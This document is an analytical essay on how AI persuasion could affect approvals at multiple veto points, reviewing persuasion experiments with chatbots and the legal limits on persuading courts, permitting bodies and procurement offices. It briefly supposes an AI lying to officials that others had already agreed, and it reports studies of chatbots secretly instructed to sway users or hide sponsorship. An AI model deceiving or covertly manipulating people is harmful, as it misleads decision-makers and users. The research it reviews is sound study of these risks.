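Many programs that need a long list of clearances succeed, although multiplying the odds of each clearance implies that hardly any would. Elinor Bowen proposed an explanation in the *Journal of Public Policy* in 1982. Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic allows one try per clearance and treats every decision as separate, but she pointed out that real promoters try again, package several clearances together, use early approvals to win later ones and cut their proposals down. The figures below illustrate these tactics and are not estimates. They all start from ten clearances, each with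 an 80% chance of approval.

| Tactic or condition | What it assumes | Chance of full approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | One separate try at each clearance | 11% |
| Cutting the proposal down | A smaller version needs only five clearances | 33% |
| Bandwagon | After the first approval, each later one has a 95% chance | 50% |
| Packaging | Two packages of five, each with an 80% chance | 64% |
| Full correlation | All ten gatekeepers always decide alike | 80% |
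| Persistence | Up to three independent tries at each clearance | 92% |

Reducing a proposal so that it needs fewer approvals deserves more attention than it gets in scenarios about persuasive AI. Removing five of the ten clearances helps about as much as raising the chance of getting each one from 80% to 90%, and nobody has to change their mind. If the power line followed an existing road instead of crossing public land, the company might not need a new law. An AI that could search thousands of possible routes and rules would be good at finding such changes, but this is planning rather than persuasion, and the company would not get the line it first wanted.

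Packaging works when it gives people a reason to accept something they dislike. A county board that opposes the line might vote for it together with a flood barrier. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, examined ten pieces of environmental legislation for such devices. Sponsors can attach a policy to other legislation or introduce it in phases, which spreads the benefits and costs. The 64% in the table is optimistic, though, because packaging adds objections as well as support, and five clearances together may be harder to get than any one alone. An AI could keep track of what hundreds of landowners and officials want and suggest packages that suit most of them, rather like the bargaining agents Krier imagines. But it cannot put a package to a vote itself, so it would first have to convince someone with the power to propose one.

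To start a bandwagon, a persuader approaches the friendliest gatekeeper first and makes sure the others hear about the approval. An AI could work out the best order and write to each official about the colleagues they respect most. It might also falsely tell every official that the others have already agreed, but this would fail once two of them spoke to each other.

Correlation is more worrying, because it can come about without any campaign. If all ten gatekeepers always decide alike, there is only one decision, and the builder's chance is 80%. This is the probabilistic version of Tsebelis's absorption, where players who agree count as one. Correlation also lowers the blocker's chance. If each of ten independent clearances has a 5% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 40%, but if the ten decisions always match, it is only 5%. Ten offices that relied on the same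 AI adviser could come close to always deciding alike.

Dissatisfied with this debate, the urban planning scholar Ernest Alexander (1989) tested how sensitive the multiplication model was in *Improbable Implementation* and found that its supposed proof depended on its assumptions and calculations. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policies. He also suggested that success may require organizations to depend on one another, whereas the model treats their decisions as separate.

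His objection to the probabilities applies equally to the 80% used here and to the more optimistic results of Bowen's tactics. Real probabilities would be hard to get, because statistics on large infrastructure projects show how often whole projects go wrong, but not the odds at each clearance. An office's approval rate is a poor substitute, because promoters drop hopeless proposals before filing them and officials often ask for changes in private before they vote. An office that approves 95% of applications may have informally turned away many other proposals.

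The overall percentages are therefore not very reliable, but some of the comparisons don't depend on them. Whatever the starting odds, raising the chance of one of many separate approvals helps a builder less than raising the chance of each one by the same amount, and correlated decisions help builders and hurt blockers.

### Asking the same official again

Persistence produces the highest figure in the table, and it seems well suited to an AI, which can write another letter with almost no effort and doesn't get discouraged. If each try has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that an official refuses all three times is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Each clearance then has a 99.2% chance, and ten of them together have a 92% chance. Oakland's 70 clearances would have about one chance in six million of all being granted with a single try each, but a 57% chance with three.

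But the calculation assumes that each attempt goes to a new official picked at random. In reality, the second letter goes to the person who refused the first, and most of her reasons for refusing still apply. She reads the law the same way, belongs to the same party and has the same information in front of her.

Suppose instead that 10% of officials will never approve the project, whatever anyone tells them, and the other 90% have an 8 in 9 chance of approving it on each try. An official picked at random still has an 80% chance of approving the first time. After one refusal, though, there is a 50% chance that the official will never approve, so the second try has only a 44% chance of success. After two refusals, that chance rises to 90%, and the third try has a 9% chance of success.

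With three tries at each of ten clearances, the project now has a 34% chance instead of 92%, and unlimited tries raise it only to 35%. A persuader would gain almost nothing after the third attempt unless it found an argument that worked on the officials who never approve. The gain from persistence depends on how many refusals are firm, which nobody has measured.

The officials in this example are also more passive than real ones, who can refuse in order to get something. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour tests two explanations of why US presidents veto bills. In the first, Congress is unsure what the president really wants and sends a bill that goes too far. Congress learns from the veto and can then send a more modest bill. In terms of the winset, the persuader asks for 3, learns that the limit is lower, and then asks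 for 1.5. The second request is more likely to succeed because it is smaller. But an official who expects a better offer has a reason to turn down the first one, so a persuader known to come back every time may get worse terms than one who asks only once.

In Gilmour's other explanation, Congress knows the president will veto the bill and passes it anyway to show outside audiences where each side stands. A persuader could likewise send the commission a proposal that was certain to fail, then use the refusal to turn voters against the commissioners.

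Repeated attempts can also do harm. An official who has refused in public has to explain herself if she later approves, and she may read the tenth letter less carefully than the first. A persuader would do better to change something between attempts, such as by bringing new evidence, offering different terms or going to another office that has the power to approve. An AI also has the patience to wait until the official leaves, but her successor may be no easier to convince.

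## Experiments on how far AI moves individual people

Tsebelis's winsets and the arithmetic of clearances show how much a persuader would gain by changing someone's mind, but not how easy that is to do. Researchers have measured this many times since 2024, nearly always by paying members of the public to exchange typed messages with a chatbot. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, is first author on three of the largest studies.

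### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Each model argued for one side of an issue, and participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. In the average setup, the conversation moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group.

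An average shift of nine points on this scale does not show how many people would vote differently, because only those who cross the middle would. Nine people in a hundred could have swung from total opposition to total support, or everyone could have moved nine points and still opposed the idea.

Personalization and model size, which people had feared would make AI more persuasive, turned out to matter little. Giving the model personal information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but the team estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team thought were the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stage.

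Training aimed at persuasion also worked on small models. Researchers built a second model to predict which of a dozen draft replies would change the participant's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A campaign's opponents could therefore probably match its persuasiveness without access to the best AI, which fits the idea of an efficient market for power.

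The most effective instruction, to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the bare instruction, including appeals to the participant's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks questions and listens without judging.

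When the models used more facts, they also made more errors. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what made the AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but the researchers also found no sign across their experiments that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. A persuader that could identify its errors could therefore drop them without losing much persuasiveness. If it couldn't identify them, it would be taking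 a risk with any audience that checks. Someone chatting for nine minutes will miss most mistakes, but an opposing lawyer with a month to prepare might find many.

### Contests with skilled humans

To compare AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. They did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research on them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

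| Human persuaders | Shift in attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterward, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

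The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as they did. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely.

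In these conversations, the AI had an advantage over experts mostly because it said more. The rules may have exaggerated this advantage, because the debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. An institution can also remove much of it by giving each side the same limit, such as ten minutes or twenty pages. The AI would then only match a coached champion, but that would still be a big change for the many people who could never have hired one.

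### Voters and their candidates

People usually care more about which party wins than about a policy statement, so their candidate preferences are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change these preferences during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, about six minutes of conversation moved preferences by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

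The effect on how Americans said they would vote was smaller. Support for each candidate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher among people who had talked to an AI arguing for that candidate than among people who had talked to one arguing for the rival. In Canada and Poland, the differences were between 6 and 10 points. In Canada, conversations in favor of Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised his support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the AI had instructions to avoid facts and evidence.

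These effects are larger than the average effect of zero that Simon and Altay cite for campaign contact in American general elections. But canvassers have to interrupt people, whereas everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so its success did not depend on hiding its purpose. And they reported how they would vote if the election were held that day, an intention that is easier to change than a vote several weeks later.

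### From opinions to acts

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought, because a commission that receives letters learns only about the people who write. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

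Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are shares of people, not points on an agreement scale, so in the second experiment about one person in five signed who otherwise would not have.

The setups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. They found no significant correlation in either experiment between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. With so few setups, they could have missed a modest link. However, supplying facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared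 with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act, and 23.7 for letting the AI mix all the strategies.

Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. In the United States, Lin and colleagues similarly found that the AI led a candidate's existing supporters to say they were more likely to vote but had no clear effect on turnout among the other side's supporters.

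A persuader who wants public pressure can therefore mobilize people who already agree, without changing anyone's mind. In the power-line case, the company might get more letters by encouraging residents who already want the line than by converting those who don't. An AI twice as good at changing minds might produce no extra letters. But the number of existing supporters limits what the company can achieve with this approach, and its opponents can mobilize their own side in the same way.

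The donations in the contest with canvassers were real but small. On average, people gave about 21 pence more of their £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with the AI than after a neutral chat, and about 7 pence more after chatting with professional canvassers. The canvassers had to type, which was unfamiliar to them, and they might have done better or worse in person.

The effect was weaker when helping a cause took effort. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise money for the organization by clicking a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average than the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded.

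The effect also depends on the kind of decision. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. It compared talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro with reading cards that also argued for one side, which was a harder comparison than a neutral chat. In the financial task, people who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake a small bonus on their investment plan than those who had read the cards. In the policy task, they were more willing to sign a petition but no more likely to donate. In the health task, the AI changed some beliefs about food supplements but did not make people more likely to pay for a trial or consult an adviser.

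Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. If an AI's effect varies this much between an investment, a petition and a packet of pills, nobody can predict from any of them how it would affect a vote on a power line.

### Acting against one's own interest

The contests with experts did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interest.

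In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz and gave most of them a chat partner. The partner was either another online worker, who could earn a bonus by persuading them, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. On about half the questions, chosen at random, the partner argued for the wrong answer. People got 62% of those questions right with a human partner and 55% with the AI, compared with 70% for people who took the quiz alone.

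The AI was therefore better than motivated humans at persuading people to make choices that cost them money, although those humans had no special training. Whether this counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on what it means to act against one's own interest. The quiz takers believed they were choosing the answer that paid. If it is enough to deceive someone about what would benefit them, the quiz is early evidence against the prediction. If the person has to know that they are giving something up, none of these experiments comes close to testing it. The deception case is more relevant to many gatekeepers, since a commissioner who approves a bad project usually thinks it is a good one.

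The AI became less convincing as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human partner, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where the AI argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise, a loss of trust that did not occur with human partners.

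That would be a problem for an AI that often misleads an official it has to keep dealing with. The trusted adviser in the story about the politician lies only after a long run of good advice, whereas the quiz partner was wrong about half the time. An experiment with one lie after fifty correct answers would test that scenario better.

The prediction has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat speed as a special advantage in chess, but it also mattered in typed argument, where the AI beat the debaters only when it could write faster and at greater length. When both sides could say the same amount, the AI and the coached debaters tied, so the idea of a ceiling may still be right for that kind of conversation. But a tie with the best humans in the experiment does not prove that nobody could do better, and newer models may beat those debaters.

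### When nobody pays people to listen

Most of these results depend on researchers paying people for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in the 19-model project that it "remains unclear" how far people will voluntarily sustain demanding political discussions with AI. However, their participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could have left after two and still been paid. Getting people to start such a conversation may be harder than keeping them in it.

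Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to discuss with a chatbot. They built one resembling the popular commercial chatbots and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They still paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week with it.

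For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The researchers chose this policy because few people have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

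The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted them by 0.034. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would produce a swing of 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion a swing of 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

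The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through. But this explains only part of the difference. Among people who received an argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat, so it lacked the volume of text that made the AI persuasive elsewhere.

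Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot were somewhat more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could try harder to persuade users, but it would probably lose more of them and be easier to catch.

This is the best evidence so far on Altman's worry that a widely used model might nudge everyone toward some belief, and it suggests that the effect would be slight over two months. It doesn't rule out a larger effect over several years, or from a model trained in a way that slants its answers on many subjects. A shift of even one percentage point could decide a close election, but it would rarely decide whether a bill gets through two chambers and is approved by a governor.

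People do raise the subject themselves when they want help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick one to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did. Openly labeling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance made no significant difference. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, the figure dropped to 40.7%, and very few people could identify the books it had favored.

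The readers probably lost little, since any of several books might have suited them, and they were about as willing as the other groups to turn down a dollar to keep their choice. Still, an official who asks an AI which of five bids looks best is more like these readers than the voters in the basic-income experiment, because she has brought the decision to the AI and may have no strong preference of her own. Unlike the readers, she may have colleagues who read the same bids and losing bidders who complain.

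There is less evidence from unpaid participants. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven Reddit communities. They invited users to talk with a chatbot about their behavior after moderators had removed their comments as toxic, and about 12% responded. Some of the conversations were thoughtful, and some users expressed remorse. But over the following month, the researchers found no significant difference in toxic behavior between users who had talked with a chatbot and a control group.

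The experiment took place in 2023 and 2024 with much weaker models than today's, and changing a habit is harder than changing an opinion. The response rate is more useful for judging campaigns. If the power company got the same 12%, it would have to invite more than 83,000 of the region's 100,000 adults to have 10,000 conversations. The Reddit users also had a reason to reply, because they had just had a comment removed, and most residents of a farming region would lack such a reason.

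### How long the effect lasts

The effect of a persuasive message may fade before anyone makes a decision. In the 19-model project, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the contests with skilled humans, most of whom had talked to their partner about ten months earlier. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers could not detect that those who had talked to the AI gave any more than the others.

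Some of the effect remained ten months after a 14-minute chat, which is impressive. But an environmental review can take far longer than ten months, so a company that won over the public at the start would have to do so again, probably several times. The decay matters less to someone who wants to influence a single vote and can wait until the week before. It also matters less once a person has signed something binding, which is one reason a builder might prefer land agreements to goodwill.

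Repeated conversations might maintain or even strengthen an opinion, but they might also annoy people. The hidden arguments about basic income had no clear cumulative effect over eight weeks, but most users saw very few of them, so this is weak evidence about someone who talks politics with an AI every evening.

### Costly acts, officials and rival AIs

Nobody in these experiments risked more than a few pounds, so the results don't show whether an AI could get someone to sell land, quit a job or break a law. Persuading someone at a veto point often means getting them to take a risk of roughly that size. A legislator who changes her vote, for example, may lose her seat. Experimenters can't ethically ask people to ruin themselves, so better evidence will probably have to come from records of real cases, such as frauds, or from experiments with larger but still harmless stakes, such as a month's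 pay.

None of the experiments tested officials, who may know far more about the subject than the participants did and so could be harder to persuade. In the contests with skilled humans, the AI still led among people who already knew more about the issue, though by 5.4 points rather than 7.0.

Perhaps the most important omission from these experiments is an opponent to argue against the AI. Lin and colleagues used AIs on both sides of each election, but each voter heard from only one of them. In a dispute over a power line, each side could also tell the public what the other side's AI was doing.

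Warnings of this kind can help if they are specific. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK. Labeling the content as AI-generated made little difference, but the chatbot became less persuasive when people first saw its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions among people who thought it was politically biased. Someone who could show that a rival's AI was following a script might therefore make it much less persuasive, though the rival would try to do the same to theirs.

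The outcome is harder to predict if two equally good AIs argued opposite sides to the same person. Their effects might cancel out, or the side with better evidence might win because each AI would expose the other's mistakes. But if people respond mainly to the number of claims, as the contests with debaters suggest, both sides would have a reason to make as many as possible. A listener without time to check hundreds of claims might put off deciding, which would benefit whoever prefers the status quo.

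## What courts, permitting bodies and procurement offices can be persuaded by

Judges, permitting officials and contract evaluators have less freedom, on paper, than participants in the persuasion experiments, who could change their minds for any reason. The law limits who may address these officials, what they may consider and how they must explain their decisions. The rules described here are American, but many other countries have similar ones.

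### Courts

Suppose a utility commission approves a power line, and opponents then use AI to turn a thousand residents against it. Those residents can't sue merely because they dislike the line. US federal courts require *standing*, meaning the person suing must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. State courts have their own versions of the rule. One farmer whose well the construction would ruin therefore has a stronger basis for suing than a thousand residents who simply oppose the line. An AI might help the opponents find that farmer, but it would be doing research rather than persuading anyone.

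Once a lawsuit begins, neither side may discuss it privately with the judge. Rules of evidence exclude much secondhand testimony, and an expert witness has to show that she used a reliable method. The other side can question her and answer every argument. Federal appeals courts normally limit each side's main brief to 13,000 words. This should reduce an AI's advantage, much as limits on speed and length did in the contests with debaters, though an AI can still help a lawyer write the best brief within the limit.

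Judges usually have to explain important decisions, and the loser can usually appeal. Appeals courts generally decide questions of law afresh but accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. A persuader who wins by misleading the judge is therefore more likely to keep the win on appeal if the misleading claims were about the facts rather than the law.

These rules cover what the parties tell the judge, but not everything she reads. Judges generally may not investigate disputed facts on their own, but they may research the law. If a judge asks a chatbot about the precedents, neither side can respond to its answer unless she tells them about it.

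### Permits and environmental review

Permitting officials apply criteria set by statute. If a utility commission may consider only need, cost and safety when reviewing a proposed power line, a moving speech about the beauty of the valley it would cross shouldn't affect the vote. If the commission rejected the line because of the speech, the developer would have grounds to appeal. But many criteria are vague. Commissioners required to serve the "public interest" can consider most arguments a persuader might make.

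Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve certain large projects. If a project might harm an endangered species, the agency must also consult federal wildlife experts, who apply their own tests, so persuading the agency isn't enough. Agencies often invite public comments, usually without a word limit, and must respond to the significant ones. A persuader who can produce hundreds of serious objections can therefore create a lot of work for an agency.

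People with standing can ask a court to review an agency's decision. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to be less demanding in these reviews. The case began when seven Utah counties proposed a railroad of about 88 miles to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railroads, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. A federal appeals court threw out the approval, mainly because it found that the Board had not sufficiently considered the extra oil drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast.

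The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) reproduces the introduction to the majority opinion, in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He wrote that courts owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and that an agency need not study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one it is approving. He also stressed that NEPA only requires a report, so an agency that has described the environmental damage may still approve the project unless another law forbids it.

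Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. In their view, the statute gave the Board no power to reject a railroad because of harm that other companies might do with the oil it carried. On that reading, no argument against oil drilling, however persuasive, could have given the Board a lawful reason to say no.

The ruling also reduced the consequences of a flawed review. The law firm Perkins Coie explains in *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* that the Court recognized judges don't always have to cancel an approval while the agency corrects the review. The lawyer Sean Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even when a court finds an error.

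This change makes an AI that is good at finding faults less useful for challenging projects in court. Suppose it finds forty omissions in a 3,600-page statement. Under the appeals court's approach, any one of them might have been enough to cancel the approval. Now a judge asks whether the agency's choices were reasonable, and even a serious omission may not stop construction. Because judges will examine agencies' decisions less closely, opponents of projects lose and builders gain, especially builders who are good at persuading agencies.

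The looser rule may not last. Glicksman (2025), a law professor, responded to the ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, whose subtitle says that sweeping deference to agencies has become a bedrock principle "all of a sudden". Only a year earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies about the meaning of ambiguous laws. A Cato Institute article welcomes the decision but points out that the Court had never ruled in favor of a NEPA challenge in earlier cases either. Some lower courts had nevertheless made the law a powerful weapon against large projects, and they could drift that way again.

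Eight justices changed the terms of environmental review for the whole country, though the change may not last. Winning an argument about a rule can matter more than winning a hundred permits, but doing so requires a real dispute, years of litigation and a majority of justices willing to agree.

### Government contracts

US agencies normally publish the factors they will judge, and their relative importance, when they hold a competition for a contract. Evaluators compare each proposal with those factors, often with separate teams for technical quality and price, and in larger competitions another official makes the final choice. Good writing can't make up for failing to meet a requirement. The Air Force rejected a Texas company's $5.1 million roofing bid over concerns about its warranty for hail and wind damage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing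 bidders, found the rejection reasonable, according to Law360's *GAO Says Warranty Gaps Reasonably Sank $5M Roofing Bid*.

Conflict-of-interest rules bar evaluators from judging companies in which they have a financial stake. They also generally prevent a company that wrote the specifications from competing for the contract. Because these rules concern financial and business ties, they might cover an evaluator who scores bids with an AI model made by one of the bidders. They would not cover a model that favors some company's products for no financial reason, and the evaluator might not notice the bias. In the e-book experiment, very few people could identify the books that a chatbot had secretly promoted.

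A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but it has to show that the agency broke procurement law or departed from its published criteria. GAO does not score the bids again. Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) shows that companies filed 1,688 protests in fiscal year 2025, and that GAO upheld 53 of the 380 it decided on their merits, or 14%. But protesters got some kind of relief in 52% of cases, which GAO calls its "effectiveness rate", because agencies often agree to correct something before GAO rules.

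GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies give its recommendations great weight. In its November 2026 report to Congress, GAO listed no case in fiscal year 2026 of an agency failing to carry out a recommendation in full. It also reported deciding every protest within 100 days, although it had extended deadlines for cases that the 2025 government shutdown interrupted.

A losing bidder can delay a rival by filing a timely protest, which usually puts the contract on hold. AI makes protests cheaper to write, but filings fell from 2,025 in fiscal 2023 to 1,688 in fiscal 2025. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the latest drop to a procurement overhaul that greatly reduced the number of contracts, so AI could still have increased protests per contract.

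The defense authorization act for 2026 includes a "loser pays" provision that penalizes unsuccessful bid protesters in certain circumstances. In *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (Washington Technology, 2025), three Covington lawyers argue that GAO's figures show no wave of frivolous protests that would justify the provision. Such a penalty could discourage careless AI-written protests, but it could also deter a small company with a good case.

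Officials are more open to persuasion before the competition starts, when they are still deciding what to buy. If a vendor convinces them that they need a certain feature, only two or three companies may be able to bid. Rivals can protest requirements that restrict competition too much, but only if they notice them in time. The vendor's advantage resembles that of the governor in Tsebelis's model, who got a line almost twice as large by writing the proposal.

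### Letters to legislators

Legislators work under far looser rules and may meet lobbyists alone, read whatever they like and vote without giving reasons. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would respond to machine-written letters as they do to letters from people. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes how students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write more. They then sent 7,200 state legislators about 35,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3.

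In the experiment, legislators' offices answered a machine's letters almost as often as a person's. The response rates differed by 2% overall and did not differ at all on three of the six issues. But a reply takes an office very little effort, and a staff member may send it without the legislator seeing the letter. The experiment did not measure whether the letters changed anyone's vote.

Its more worrying implication is that if legislators can't tell which letters come from voters, fake ones may mislead them about public opinion. They may also stop trusting email altogether, and then real voters would lose a way to reach them.

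Language models have become much better since 2020, and real campaigns now send AI-written letters to regulators and planners. The petition experiments suggest that a campaign may not need to invent constituents. If a chatbot can persuade real supporters to sign a petition, it can probably persuade some of them to write to a legislator. Checking that the senders exist would not stop such a campaign.

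### Judges and machine advice

Judges can be influenced by sympathy for a defendant as well as by legal arguments. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave judges a realistic war-crimes case with briefs and a record, and varied the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. They reported that judges were more likely than law students to side with a sympathetic defendant and less influenced by precedent. Requiring judges to give reasons might not expose this, because they can write the same legal argument whether or not sympathy changed their decision.

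*Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on the same case. The model followed the law more closely than the judges had, much as the students did. The same researchers later got similar results with several other leading models. This doesn't mean the models would make better judges, since few people would want students deciding court cases. But it suggests that a judge who relied on an AI's analysis might give more weight to precedent and less to sympathy. An advocate would then do better with technical arguments than with a moving story.

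Researchers have studied machine advice for longer in criminal courts, where many American judges see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. In the first randomized field trial, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates about reoffending were not significantly different from those of judges who hadn't seen it. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of influence, because a judge may have made the same decision without the score.

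The results vary by place. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and a second one in Polk County, Iowa, where the same kind of score did change judges' decisions, toward both more lenient and harsher conditions for release. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. Judges there departed from it more for some groups than for others, with more lenient sentences than it recommended for young defendants and harsher ones for Black defendants.

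Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but a risk score is a poor stand-in for a persuasive AI because it can't answer a judge's doubts or write her ruling. Most scores come from simple formulas based on a few facts, such as age and criminal record.

Judges have started to use language models. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% used one often. The researchers had drawn a random sample of 502 judges, so most did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

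LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30% of the judges used AI for legal research, but only 1.8% used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case. The research matters more for persuasion because it usually comes before the decision. An AI that leaves out an awkward precedent at that stage could affect the outcome even if it drafts none of the ruling.

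*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest experiment on judges and language models, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. Two groups got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and one of these also received training in how to use it. The third group got no access. Courts with more judges trained to use JudgeGPT resolved more cases, about 6% more per year at the median level of exposure.

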